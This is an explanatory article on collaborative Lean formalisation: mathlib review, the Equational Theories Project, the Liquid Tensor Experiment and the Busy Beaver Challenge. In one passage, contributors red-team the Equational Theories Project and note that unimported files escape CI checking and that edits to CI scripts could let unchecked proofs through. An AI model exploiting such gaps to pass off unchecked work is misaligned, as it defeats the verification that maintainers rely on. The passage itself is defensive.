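Several other linters are simpler. One flags unused arguments in a theorem, which sometimes reveals that the theorem holds more generally than its author realised. Another checks whether an author has raised Lean's time limit for a whole file instead of a single theorem, since that usually means there is a deeper problem. Style linters check spacing and line length, so reviewers don't have to.

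A linter can only enforce a rule that somebody has written as a program. One linter requires every definition to have a docstring, a comment explaining the definition. Missing docstrings were the most common linter error in 2020, according to van Doorn and colleagues. The linter accepts any docstring, even a misleading one, so a reviewer still has to read it. Authors can also exempt a definition or theorem from a particular linter, because most rules have legitimate exceptions.

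### Technical debt

Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create work later. Mathlib took on a lot of it when the community moved the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is effectively a different language. Volunteers converted about a million lines in ten months. To keep up this speed, they worked around problems and marked each one with a comment called a porting note. By the summer of 2023 there were well over 5,000 porting notes. About 1,500 remained two years later, even after three people had spent the first quarter of 2025 clearing most of the backlog.

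A new version of Lean comes out every month and sometimes needs workarounds too, which add to the debt. Contributors mark these with a similar comment. Once a week, a script counts the marked workarounds and posts the totals and changes on Zulip, the community's chat site. CI posts the same counts on each pull request, so a reviewer can see whether it would add to the debt.

Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that this system has a weakness, because people tend to work on the debt that the script counts. Nobody counts badly organised folders or unwritten policies that newcomers can't look up, so the community keeps a separate list of such problems that anyone can add to.

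### The queue crisis and after

In July 2022 the number of pull requests waiting for review shot up. The maintainer Johan Commelin wrote in *PSA* (2022) that neglected ones were blocking other work and causing a lot of stress. He promised a long-term solution and presented one in September.

*mathlib organization* (Commelin, 2022) described two underlying problems. First, mathlib's 25 maintainers reviewed contributions, ran the website, moderated the chat and discussed funding, so appointing another maintainer was a bigger decision than it needed to be. Second, it was unclear who was responsible for a given pull request. Anyone who commented on one a few times seemed to have claimed it, whether they meant to or not.

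The solution was to create a second team, the reviewers, who could read a pull request in detail and recommend it. A maintainer would then only check that it fitted the library as a whole. Commelin compared the maintainers to journal editors. Nine reviewers joined in September and two more in October. Subject labels date from the same period. So does the rule that a maintainer who wants the final say on a pull request should assign it to themselves.

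Reviewers have taken some of the load off the maintainers. In *Scaling mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) found that reviewers had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests, or one in three, before a maintainer approved them.

Reviewers had trouble finding the right pull request to review. The old queue put the least recently updated pull requests first, so an author who kept improving their work could end up at the back. Even a bystander's comment or a bot's message counts as an update on GitHub. In 2024 Commelin and Michael Rothgang built a dashboard that works out the total time each pull request has spent in review. In Commelin's *queueboard* (2024), the thread in which they announced it, other users suggested features almost immediately. Mario Carneiro asked for a page telling authors why their pull request was not on the queue, and Rothgang added one within a month. The Lean community's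 *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* now also has a graph of which pull requests are blocking others and a page for maintainers with only a few minutes to spare.

Mathlib's maintainers now handle far more work than they used to. In April 2020 mathlib recorded 264 changes, most of them single pull requests. The maintainers first merged more than 1,000 in a month in October 2024, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. Submissions grew even faster. An early edition of the *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* listed 1,065 open pull requests in September 2024, and by 2025 there were about 1,500.

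Many open pull requests are not waiting for a reviewer, because their authors are still working on them or they depend on something else. In its plan for the year from October 2025, the Mathlib Initiative, a programme that supports the maintainers, put the review backlog at about 300 pull requests, with a median wait of around two weeks. It called this the main constraint on mathlib's growth. Xie and colleagues still cited the same figures in May 2026.

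The number of maintainers has hardly changed since the crisis. Baanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was around 30 and growing steadily, but Rothgang counted 28 that January and 26 in seminar slides from October, one more than in 2022. The number of reviewers who are not maintainers grew from 11 to 27 over those three years, while hundreds of new contributors joined.

The Mathlib Initiative plans to relieve the shortage with a professional editorial team of research mathematicians, who will sort incoming pull requests, do initial reviews and find the right expert for each. A donation described in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko* funds the Initiative. Its target was for authors to get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

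Some authors were still waiting much longer in May 2026, when the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* showed these among others:

| Pull request | Lines added | Days in review | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| #29744, directed hypergraphs, by a new contributor | 391 | 97 | 2, both from bots |
| #34507, a proof of the AKS test for prime numbers | 653 | 74 | 52 |
| #33714, existence of Riemannian metrics, by a new contributor | 680 | 68 | 200 |
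| #37624, theorems about composing maps of graphs | 25 | 39 | 1, from a bot |

These are slow cases, and the days in review can include several rounds of comments. The delays also had different causes. The Riemannian metrics contribution got plenty of attention but needed a lot of discussion, while nobody had yet replied to the hypergraphs contributor, although a reviewer was assigned.

### Is the review worth the wait?

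Review takes time from maintainers' own mathematics, and they have little to spare. Many contributors are volunteers, and most maintainers also teach, do administrative work or supervise students. For a newcomer, a long silence after months of work must be discouraging, and even a trivial contribution can get stuck. In July 2025 the list of pull requests awaiting a maintainer included a newcomer's three-line addition, labelled `easy`, that had been in review for 67 days.

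The maintainers' main reply is that people learn through review. Most contributors have made only a handful of pull requests, and few arrive knowing how to write Lean that others can build on. *Mathlib's values* suggests that newcomers often gain more from what they learn than mathlib gains from their code. When Commelin announced the crisis in 2022, Damiano Testa thanked the maintainers and said he was usually much happier with the merged version than with his original. He preferred the process to be "slow and thorough" rather than "quick and sloppy". Testa later wrote several of the tools that reviewers now use, so teaching him also benefited mathlib. But his view may not be representative, because contributors who gave up while waiting are unlikely to post thanks.

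The other reply is that without review the library would become unusable. This is hard to test. Baanen and colleagues admit that they can't measure the effect of their methods precisely, and point to mathlib's continued growth as a sign that these methods work. Growth alone is weak evidence, since mathlib might have grown even faster with lower standards. The port to Lean 4 is better evidence, because the community deliberately put speed first and left the tidying for later. It had a working library in ten months, but people were still clearing up two years afterwards. Those porters were experienced users who marked their shortcuts as they went, whereas a newcomer whose definition is slightly wrong for the library usually doesn't know it, and so would leave no note of the problem.

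Some delays could be shortened without any loss of quality. When a pull request waits 97 days without a human comment, the cause is a shortage of reviewers rather than their standards, and nobody learns anything from the wait. Reviewers have begun to ration their time, and many will only review work by a human author because they see little point in teaching an AI system.

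## How did the Equational Theories Project accept proofs from strangers?

The Equational Theories Project could accept proofs from strangers because Lean could check them, whoever they came from. Terence Tao launched the project in September 2024 to settle about 22 million yes-or-no questions in algebra, and any contribution that correctly answered some of them was useful. Contributions therefore had to meet fewer requirements than in mathlib, where reviewers spend most of their time deciding whether correct code belongs in a permanent library. More than fifty people contributed, and on 14 April 2025 they settled the last question.

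### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that turns any two elements of the set into an element of the same set. The operation need not obey any other rule. For example, the integers with subtraction form a magma.

An equational law is an equation built from variables and ◇, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. A magma satisfies a law if the equation holds for every choice of elements. The integers with subtraction do not satisfy the commutative law, because 3 − 2 does not equal 2 − 3.

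One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, the commutative law implies x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x, since y ◇ z is an element of the magma. A single magma that satisfies the first law but not the second refutes an implication.

The project covered every law with at most four ◇ signs. Removing duplicates, such as laws that differ only in their variable names, left 4,694. Each has a number; the commutative law is E43 and the associative law is E4512. Each law might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. Earlier mathematicians had worked out the implications among 60 laws of a particular type, but Bolan and colleagues know of no previous attempt to do this for thousands of laws.

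Nobody could be sure at the start that the project would finish, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of laws whether one implies the other. A true implication can always be proved by repeatedly substituting one side of the assumed law for the other, but the proof can be very long. A false implication may have only infinite counterexamples, which a computer can't find by trying finite tables.

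### A refutation by hand

Law E1286 is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Does it imply E3, the law x = x ◇ x? The Equational Theories Project's blueprint, a human-readable account of the proofs with links to the Lean code, suggests where to look for a counterexample. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, define x ◇ y as x + 7y, and keep only the remainder on division by 11. Working outwards from the innermost brackets of E1286 gives:

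- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = (8x + 7y) + 7y = 8x + 14y, which is the same as 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y

Since 56 is one more than a multiple of 11 and 22 is a multiple of 11, the last line equals x, so this magma satisfies E1286. It doesn't satisfy E3, because 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so E1286 does not imply E3.

Contributors could find the numbers 1 and 7 without guessing, because a program can quickly test every pair of coefficients modulo many different primes. If x ◇ y is ax + by, the same calculation shows that E1286 holds exactly when a³b + ab² = 1 and a + a²b² + b² = 0, while E3 holds exactly when a + b = 1. With a = 1 and b = 7, the three left-hand sides are 56, 99 and 8, which leave remainders of 1, 0 and 8 on division by 11, so E1286 holds and E3 fails. Modulo 7, the operation 2x + 6y also satisfies E1286, but 2 + 6 leaves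 a remainder of 1, so it satisfies E3 too and does not refute the claim that E1286 implies E3.

### From 22 million questions to 600,000 proofs

Contributors proved only a small fraction of the answers directly. The totals in this table include the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself:

| | Total | Formalised in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| True implications | 8,178,279 | 10,657 |
| False implications | 13,855,357 | 586,925 |

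The rest follow by transitivity and duality. Transitivity means that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. It also yields new refutations, because if A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C either.

The law x = y shows how much work this saves. Only a magma with a single element satisfies it, and such a magma satisfies every law, so x = y implies every law on the list. The project found that 1,496 of the laws, counting x = y itself, are equivalent to it. Many are easy to spot. For instance, if x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z, then every element equals the same y ◇ z, so there is only one element. Each of the 1,496 implies all 4,694 laws, which accounts for about 7 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

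Duality means that reversing every product in both laws does not change whether an implication is true. Reversing E1286 gives E2301, x = (y ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x))) ◇ y, and E3 stays the same. The reversed operation, 7x + y modulo 11, satisfies E2301, but 1 ◇ 1 is still 8, so the counterexample showing that E1286 does not imply E3 also shows that E2301 does not imply E3.

Contributors could also use a custom command called `Facts` to group refutations from the same magma in a single Lean theorem. For example, a magma that satisfies ten laws and fails a hundred others refutes a thousand implications.

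Lean would have taken far too long to compile 22 million theorems, so programs outside Lean apply transitivity and duality to the 600,000 or so that it has checked. Lean has therefore not checked the last step for most of the answers. The step is simple, and Bolan and colleagues say Lean could in principle do it too, but the programs are ordinary software and can have bugs.

The day after the project reached its goal, Mario Carneiro reported with amusement in *Writing the paper* (2025), a discussion thread started by Tao, that he had "proved false" using a script that lists the Lean theorems behind a given answer. According to the script, a law numbered 374794 both implied x = y and did not. Tao asked whether the script had confused finite magmas with infinite ones. The theorems' names suggest that it had, since one is labelled as a result about finite magmas. The two theorems were compatible,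 and the error was in how the script combined them. The law was also too long to be among the project's 4,694 laws.

### How contributors found the answers

The easiest way to refute an implication is to try small magmas. A magma with four elements is a table of 16 entries with four choices for each, so there are about 4.3 billion tables. Contributors tested all of them, and all the smaller ones, in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 magmas refuted more than 13.6 million implications. There are about 300 quadrillion five-element tables, too many to test, but contributors could still search special kinds of larger magma, such as the linear ones used above.

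For true implications, contributors mostly used automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. Vampire and Prover9, the two they used most, assume that the conclusion is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. These programs are complicated and may have bugs, so contributors used scripts to translate each proof into Lean, where the kernel checked it.

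By 16 October 2024, about three weeks after the launch, only 362 implications were still undecided. Those took another six months.

Many of the difficult cases were false implications that needed an infinite counterexample. Contributors often built these with a greedy method, filling in an infinite table one entry at a time. They used it, for example, to show that E73, x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. The construction starts with four elements and four entries: 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 1 ◇ 0 = 3 and 0 ◇ 2 = 0. Then 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) is 2 but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 is 3, so the second equation fails however the rest of the table is filled in.

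The remaining task is to fill the empty places without breaking E73. To fill the place for a ◇ b, the method adds a new element c and sets a ◇ b = c. If b already equals d ◇ a for some d, then E73 requires d = a ◇ (a ◇ (d ◇ a)) = a ◇ c, so the table also needs the entry a ◇ c = d. This fails if d ◇ a and e ◇ a both equal b for different d and e, because a ◇ c would have to equal both d and e. The method therefore also requires that no column of the table repeats an entry, and every new entry must obey this rule too. Harder laws require more rules, each with its own special cases.

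People checking these arguments by hand often missed one of the special cases. According to Bolan and colleagues, theorem provers and Lean revealed important gaps, some of which forced contributors to substantially change the rules.

The hardest case was showing that E1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply E817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). The proof starts with a magma that will serve as the set of squares (elements of the form x ◇ x) and enlarges it in stages, combining several of the project's methods. It took months to find and formalise. Several people wrote the Lean version, which has just over 4,000 lines, revising both it and the blueprint as they worked.

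Large language models contributed little to the Equational Theories Project. ChatGPT once guessed rewriting rules that, after contributors had verified them, settled every implication from one of the laws, E3523. On most of the difficult cases, the models of the time suggested nothing new to the participants. AI soon played a much larger part in such work. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a 2026 project on related structures called semigroups. AI agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, while people chose the targets and approved the outcomes.

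Participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another. After training on 60% of the answers, it was right about 99.7% of the implications it had not seen. Its predictions could help people decide what to try first, but across the whole list it would get about 66,000 answers wrong, and nobody could tell which ones without proofs.

### From claim to merge

Most contributions began as a conversation on Zulip. When an idea seemed worth pursuing, the organisers created a task on the project's GitHub dashboard. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it, and a script let only one person hold it at a time. Anyone who got stuck could comment again to give up the task so that somebody else could take over.

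The contributor then wrote the Lean code and opened a pull request linked to the task. Continuous integration compiled the code, and two programs, `lean4checker` and `lean4lean`, rechecked the proofs. The project allowed only a small set of trusted axioms. It also banned `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. A reviewer also looked at the pull request, and if there were no problems, a maintainer merged it and the task was complete.

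In an earlier Lean project, on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, Tao tracked the claims by hand. Shreyas Srinivas, a doctoral student in computer science, designed the new system, and Pietro Monticone, a student at the University of Trento, wrote most of the scripts. They spent two months improving and repairing it. The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same method.

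A very short contribution might look like this:

```
theorem Equation43_implies_Equation4531 (G : Type*) [Magma G]
    (h : Equation43 G) : Equation4531 G :=
  fun x y z => h x (y ◇ z)
```

This is the earlier implication from the commutative law. The first two lines state that if a magma G satisfies E43, then it satisfies E4531. The last line proves it by applying the commutative law to x and y ◇ z. A reviewer can see from the statement which question the theorem answers. The statement would be just as easy to read if the proof were a thousand times longer and written by a program.

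Contributors tagged each theorem of this kind so that scripts could find it and update the public list of open questions. They marked a result as a conjecture if it had an informal proof that nobody had yet written in Lean. Other tools let people take part without knowing Lean. A participant could type a finite table into the Finite Magma Explorer, a web page that showed which laws the table satisfied and whether it settled an open question.

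The project attracted the mix of people that machine-checking was supposed to make possible. Its paper has 34 authors, including university mathematicians, company employees and several people who list no affiliation. Bolan and colleagues mention contributors without graduate training in mathematics, and mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant.

### What the maintainers had to check

Maintainers had to review the definitions. If someone had misplaced a bracket in the Lean version of E1286, every theorem stated for E1286 would have been about a different law, and the kernel would still have accepted them all. The project also needed each law in two forms, one for proving particular implications and one for proving general facts such as duality. A custom command generated both forms, and theorems relating them, from a single description. This left fewer places for a typing mistake,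 but a person still had to check the description.

In early October 2024 Tao suggested that participants "red team" the project by looking for ways in which a faulty AI or a mischievous person could compromise it. Srinivas (2024), in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming*, pointed out that some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and that all he could be sure of was that Lean had built them. But if a maintainer merged a file that no other file imported, continuous integration would never compile it, and the build would pass with its proofs unchecked. Daniel Weber, another contributor, proposed a test that every file was imported, as mathlib has. Reviewers also had to watch for changes to the continuous integration scripts, because a pull request that weakened them could let anything through.

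A bug in a script could waste people's time even if no false theorem got in. Bolan and colleagues give the example of an indexing error that generates many spurious conjectures, which contributors then try to prove. Lean would reject the bad proofs, but it couldn't detect that the conjectures were spurious.

Maintainers also created the tasks, gave people a fair chance to claim them, welcomed newcomers and helped contributors who were stuck on a proof. They had to know the mathematics and the software well enough to make technical decisions. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to a principal investigator's in a large laboratory experiment. They recommend having maintainers in different time zones, so that someone is available when the automation fails, and keeping a regular log. Tao wrote log entries daily during the busiest period.

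The project had too few maintainers at first, and some of the resulting mistakes were permanent. Participants developed their own theory of free magmas, which consist of all the expressions one can build from a given set of variables. By the time they discovered that mathlib already had free magmas, too much code used their version for replacing it to be worth the effort. They also put the original list of laws into one file, which made some of their Lean files unmanageably large. The kernel couldn't detect these mistakes because they were organisational, not logical.

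Srinivas considered this the main lesson of the project. In *Citations to the ETP*, a thread begun by Brox (2025), he objected to an article that described the collaboration as "trustless". He wrote that participants still had to trust Lean's kernel and the software that ran it, and that anyone planning a similar project should appoint many maintainers who can review the work. This work depended on volunteers. Tao had no funding for the project and thought in October 2024 that it would probably need paid help if it doubled in size.

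Participants also discussed who should be an author. Polymath papers had appeared under a pseudonym, and Tao said many contributors, including him, had been unable to list them in reviews at their universities. Carneiro thought the pseudonym had ended up directing attention to the famous names. The Equational Theories Project therefore published under its members' real names, in alphabetical order, with a separate account of what each person had done. This didn't resolve Srinivas's question of how authors could take responsibility for the whole paper, as they traditionally do, when no single person could vouch for every contribution.

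### Errors in informal proofs

Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs contained non-trivial errors. They give no count, so the error rate can't be compared with that of ordinary mathematics. Contributors may also have been less careful because they knew that Lean would check the result.

Computer-generated proofs could also be wrong, usually because someone had asked the wrong question. A function from a finite set to itself never repeats a value if and only if it reaches every element. Contributors often gave Prover9 this fact as an assumption about multiplication on the right by a fixed element. Part of this assumption is that for all x, y and z, if y ◇ x = z ◇ x then y = z. But Prover9 applies "for all" only to the formula immediately after it, unless brackets indicate otherwise. Without brackets, it reads this part as "if y ◇ x = z ◇ x for all x, y and z, then any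 two elements are equal". This is true of almost any magma, because the condition almost never holds, so Prover9 would wrongly conclude that multiplication on the right reaches every element.

Mistakes of this type led participants to false proofs about E677, which became the last open problem in the project.

### The last finite case

During the project, participants added the goal of determining which implications hold for finite magmas. Every implication that holds for all magmas also holds for finite ones, and 820 others turned out to hold only for finite magmas. By December 2024 the only question left, apart from its mirror image, was whether E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in every finite magma. Contributors had already used the greedy method to show that the implication fails in general, but their counterexample was infinite.

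Tao (2024) opened a thread on the problem in *FINITE*, and within two days the participants had found a simpler way to state it. Under E677, every x is the product of y and some element, in that order, so multiplying on the left by y reaches every element. In a finite magma, this multiplication therefore never repeats a value, so one can cancel y from the left of both sides of an equation.

Suppose that for some x there is a y with y ◇ x = x. Then E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). E677 with x in place of y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Equating the two right-hand sides and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. So ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = y ◇ x = x, as E255 requires. A counterexample must therefore contain an element x for which y ◇ x is never x. This also explains how a mistake in Prover9's input could "prove" the implication.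 If multiplication on the right by x reached every element, then y ◇ x would equal x for some y.

Such a magma was hard to find. Participants proved that no finite linear magma could work. They also had few other examples to start from, because hardly any small magmas satisfy E677, and none with 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 elements do. By January 2026 they knew of magmas satisfying E677 in about 40 different sizes up to 100, some found by gluing smaller ones together, but all of them also satisfied E255.

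David Roberts announced the answer in December 2026 on his blog, theHigherGeometer, in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026): some finite magmas satisfy E677 but not E255. His post includes an image of the Finite Magma Explorer confirming this. Bolan and colleagues had guessed that the implication was false, and the earlier "proofs" of it from Prover9 were wrong. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a translation of any of them.

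### Why the project succeeded

Bolan and colleagues attribute the project's success to several conditions, many of which concern the problem itself. The goal was clear, and anyone could see how many questions remained. Most needed little advanced mathematics. The questions ranged from very easy to very hard, so a method that failed on the hardest cases could still settle thousands of others. Contributors could also work on a few laws without understanding the rest of the project, an advantage that Polymath1 lacked.

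Other conditions depended on the organisers, who kept all discussion on one Zulip channel and all code in one repository, and built tools that let participants explore the results while the work was under way. They also welcomed unplanned methods. One contributor joined after the start with a theory of how to reduce expressions to a standard form, which helped settle further cases. Existing theorem provers suited the problem well, although several participants had to learn to use them from scratch.

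Tao and his colleagues had chosen the problem partly because it suited this way of working. Their success is strong evidence that strangers can collaborate through Lean on a problem that divides into millions of small, separate questions, but weaker evidence about research in general. The definitions were also unusually simple. A magma takes a few lines of Lean and a law takes one, so reviewers could check the statements quickly. In the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, by contrast, participants spent much of the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, before they could formalise the mathematics that used it.

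Bolan and colleagues suspect that by using theorem provers so early, they missed some interesting proofs that people could have found and understood. Participants did work out a detailed theory of when two expressions must be equal under the law E854, x = x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ (x ◇ z)), and used it to refute implications. A computer search later found finite tables that refuted the same implications, and if the tables had come first, nobody would have developed the theory.

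## Which other collaborations have relied on a proof checker, and when did it help?

The Equational Theories Project followed several other collaborations that relied on a proof checker. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, specialists checked a difficult proof because its author was not sure of it. Volunteers in the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project formalised a new paper before its authors submitted it to a journal. The Busy Beaver Challenge began by cross-checking ordinary programs and only later produced a formal proof. The check helped most in the Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Busy Beaver Challenge, where people had good reason for doubt.

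### A proof its author doubted

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at the University of Bonn, was developing condensed mathematics with Dustin Clausen. The theory uses objects called condensed sets in place of topological spaces, which combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual topology or the discrete topology, in which every number is isolated. The function that sends each number in the discrete version to itself in the usual version is continuous, but its inverse is not, so the two versions are different. The usual algebraic test, which checks whether the function merges or misses any elements, does not detect this difference, but the corresponding test for condensed sets does. To apply the theory to the real numbers, Clausen and Scholze needed a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which they proved in 2019.

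Scholze was not entirely sure of the proof and, according to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), suspected that referees would not look deeply enough into one part of it. Johan Commelin, a mathlib maintainer, was keen to formalise it but worried that after two years of work other mathematicians would not care, since they already believed Scholze. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the check. Scholze did so on 5 December 2020, in a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London.

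The challenge was open to users of any proof assistant, but Buzzard writes in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that apparently only Lean's users took it up. Commelin and Adam Topaz led a team of specialists, with about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists. Many of the mathematicians were number theorists or arithmetic geometers.

They began by formalizing the statement of Theorem 9.4, a technical result in Scholze's lecture notes, and had finished this by 20 January 2021 (Commelin 2021, *liquid tensor experiment*). Commelin proposed that one group prove the theorem while another independently showed that it implied the main theorem. He and Patrick Massot also wrote a blueprint that showed where work was still needed and that mathematicians could follow without knowing Lean.

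The team announced a proof of Theorem 9.4 on 28 May 2021. This was the part Scholze had been unsure about, so the team had answered his main question within six months. The rest took another year. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced that Lean had checked the whole theorem on 14 July 2022.

The work also made the proof easier to follow. Scholze could not keep all the objects in his "RAM", and expected readers to have the same trouble. He described Lean as an assistant for getting through the "thick jungle" of the argument. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give much of the credit to abstraction boundaries. Once the team had agreed on an object's properties, people could use them without thinking about how somebody else had constructed the object.

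Lean could not check whether the team's definitions matched Scholze's. Commelin warned in a 2022 talk that a bad definition, whether accidental or malicious, can make a theorem trivial. He compared the Lean statement to Magritte's picture of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe". The team therefore supplied what *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) calls a "test suite", which readers could use to check whether the objects behaved as they should.

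More than a year after the proof was finished, *Towards solid abelian groups* (2023) still listed moving the proof's code into mathlib as work to be done.

### A new paper in three weeks

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture concerns sets of strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. If eight strings form a subspace, adding any two of them gives one of the same eight, whereas eight linearly independent strings have 29 different sums. The number of different sums therefore measures how much structure a set has.

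Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved Marton's conjecture in a 33-page paper, *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023). They showed that if a set A has at most K times as many sums as elements, then A can be covered by shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A, and the number of copies needed is at most a constant times a fixed power of K. Tao and Yaël Dillies set up a Lean project, and volunteers finished formalising the main theorem in three weeks, before the paper had been submitted.

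The blueprint allowed so many people to work at once. Tao wrote it mostly in advance, drawing heavily on the paper and breaking the argument into small lemmas. Massot's software displayed these as a graph, coloured to show each one's progress. The organisers also stated many lemmas in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof, so volunteers could use them straight away.

Tao assigned the early tasks by hand. One was the Ruzsa covering lemma, which did not depend on anything else in the project and turned out to be in mathlib already. Most of the others used a quantity called Ruzsa distance, but people could start on some of those arguments by assuming its basic properties, before it had a working definition. Somebody else could take the paper's appendix, which derives the conjecture in about a page from a version stated in terms of entropy.

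Tao was struck by how much this "decoupled" the contributors. Someone could prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument. A mathematician who understood it could improve the blueprint without learning Lean, and a Lean expert could work on the definitions without knowing the field.

Somebody had to write the plan, or blueprint, and Tao (2023) considered this as important as the Lean code. He also pointed out that his paper was unusually short and elementary. A larger project would need a group to write its blueprint while the formalization was under way. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), on a theorem about the convergence of Fourier series, describes such a case. Asgar Jamneshan, Rajula Srivastava and Christoph Thiele wrote a detailed blueprint for people outside the field, and other participants sent in corrections.

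Lean settled less doubt here than in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because the authors were not asking for help with a step they doubted. The main benefit was that referees would receive a paper whose central theorem had already been fully checked. They would still have to judge the exposition and the importance of the result. The speed of the formalization also depended on the subject. In some parts of number theory at the time, just stating the main theorem of a recent paper in Lean would have been a very long project.

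Volunteers also built on the formal proof. According to the project's own description, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, they formalised an improvement by Jyun-Jie Liao that lowered the power of K, as well as several consequences of the theorem. They then started on a version for other groups and on moving general material to mathlib.

### The Busy Beaver problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. This one has two states, A and B:

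| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move right, halt |

If the machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, it halts on its sixth step. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. No two-state machine that halts takes more than six steps, so BB(2) = 6.

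Finding BB(5) requires showing that every five-state machine either halts by a certain step or never halts. Proving that a machine never halts is hard because no single method works for all machines. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out that another halting machine might run longer.

Earlier work had been hard to check. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107 relied on printouts of the last unresolved machines, which he had examined to his own "satisfaction". In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unresolved. The program was about 6,000 lines of uncommented code, and other researchers gave up trying to review it.

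Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student in Ireland, started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 so that people could work together to finish determining the fifth Busy Beaver value. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that hundreds of people joined its discussions. Most contributors had no academic affiliation and were students or worked in software. Some were anonymous, and most never met in person.

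### Checking programs against each other

Stérin split the problem so that people could check the parts separately. In December 2021 he ran a program that listed the machines worth studying and simulated each one. According to bbchallenge, the project's website, 88,664,064 machines exceeded the program's time or memory limits and were left unresolved. Volunteers, who could use any programming language, then wrote "deciders", programs that each prove that machines of a certain kind never halt.

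A discussion in bbchallenge's *[Decider] Backward reasoning* shows how easily a decider could go wrong. The program worked backwards from every situation in which a machine would halt. If every possible history reached a dead end within 300 steps, the machine could not halt after a longer run. An early version settled 2,243,340 machines, and a bug fix reduced this to 2,035,610. Tony Guilfoyle, a newcomer learning by reproducing old results, later wrote his own version and got 2,035,598.

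The programs disagreed about twelve machines. For each, Guilfoyle could supply a starting tape on which the machine ran for 500 steps and then halted, so its possible histories did not all end within 300 steps. The error was in a shortcut meant to skip situations that the program had already examined. It encoded each situation as a string of characters without marking where one piece of information ended and the next began, or which cell was the starting point. Two different situations could get the same string, and the program would then skip one of them. The shortcut was unnecessary, because a correct search never reaches the same situation twice.

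On 2 October 2022 the organisers withdrew all of the decider's results, which raised the number of unresolved machines back to 3,574,222. They announced in bbchallenge's *Bug in backward reasoning, back to 3,574,222 machines* (2022) that they would not use the decider again without a fully independent reproduction. The rules in bbchallenge's *[Debate & Vote] Deciders' validation process* required this of every decider. The author had to publish the code and results, and somebody else had to write a second version that gave matching results. The decider also needed a written proof of correctness, checked by another person, and had to settle at least 10% of the remaining machines. Stérin planned to announce each candidate and accept it if nobody objected within about two weeks.

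Guilfoyle suggested an easier way to establish trust. A decider could output evidence for each machine, such as the two steps at which a looping machine was in exactly the same situation. A short, separate program could then check the evidence, so nobody would need to trust the decider. One of his searches took about twelve hours to find 566 machines, but checking them took 0.4 seconds. Lean separates tactics from its kernel for the same reason. Stérin liked the idea and hoped that Coq or Lean could eventually do the checking.

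### What the Coq proof added

The website had described formal proof as desirable but "extremely demanding". Contributors began writing formal proofs on their own initiative. In 2022, Nathan Fenner verified some deciders with another tool, Dafny. Maja Kądziołka, a self-taught programmer known as mei, later translated several proofs into Coq, as Rocq was then called.

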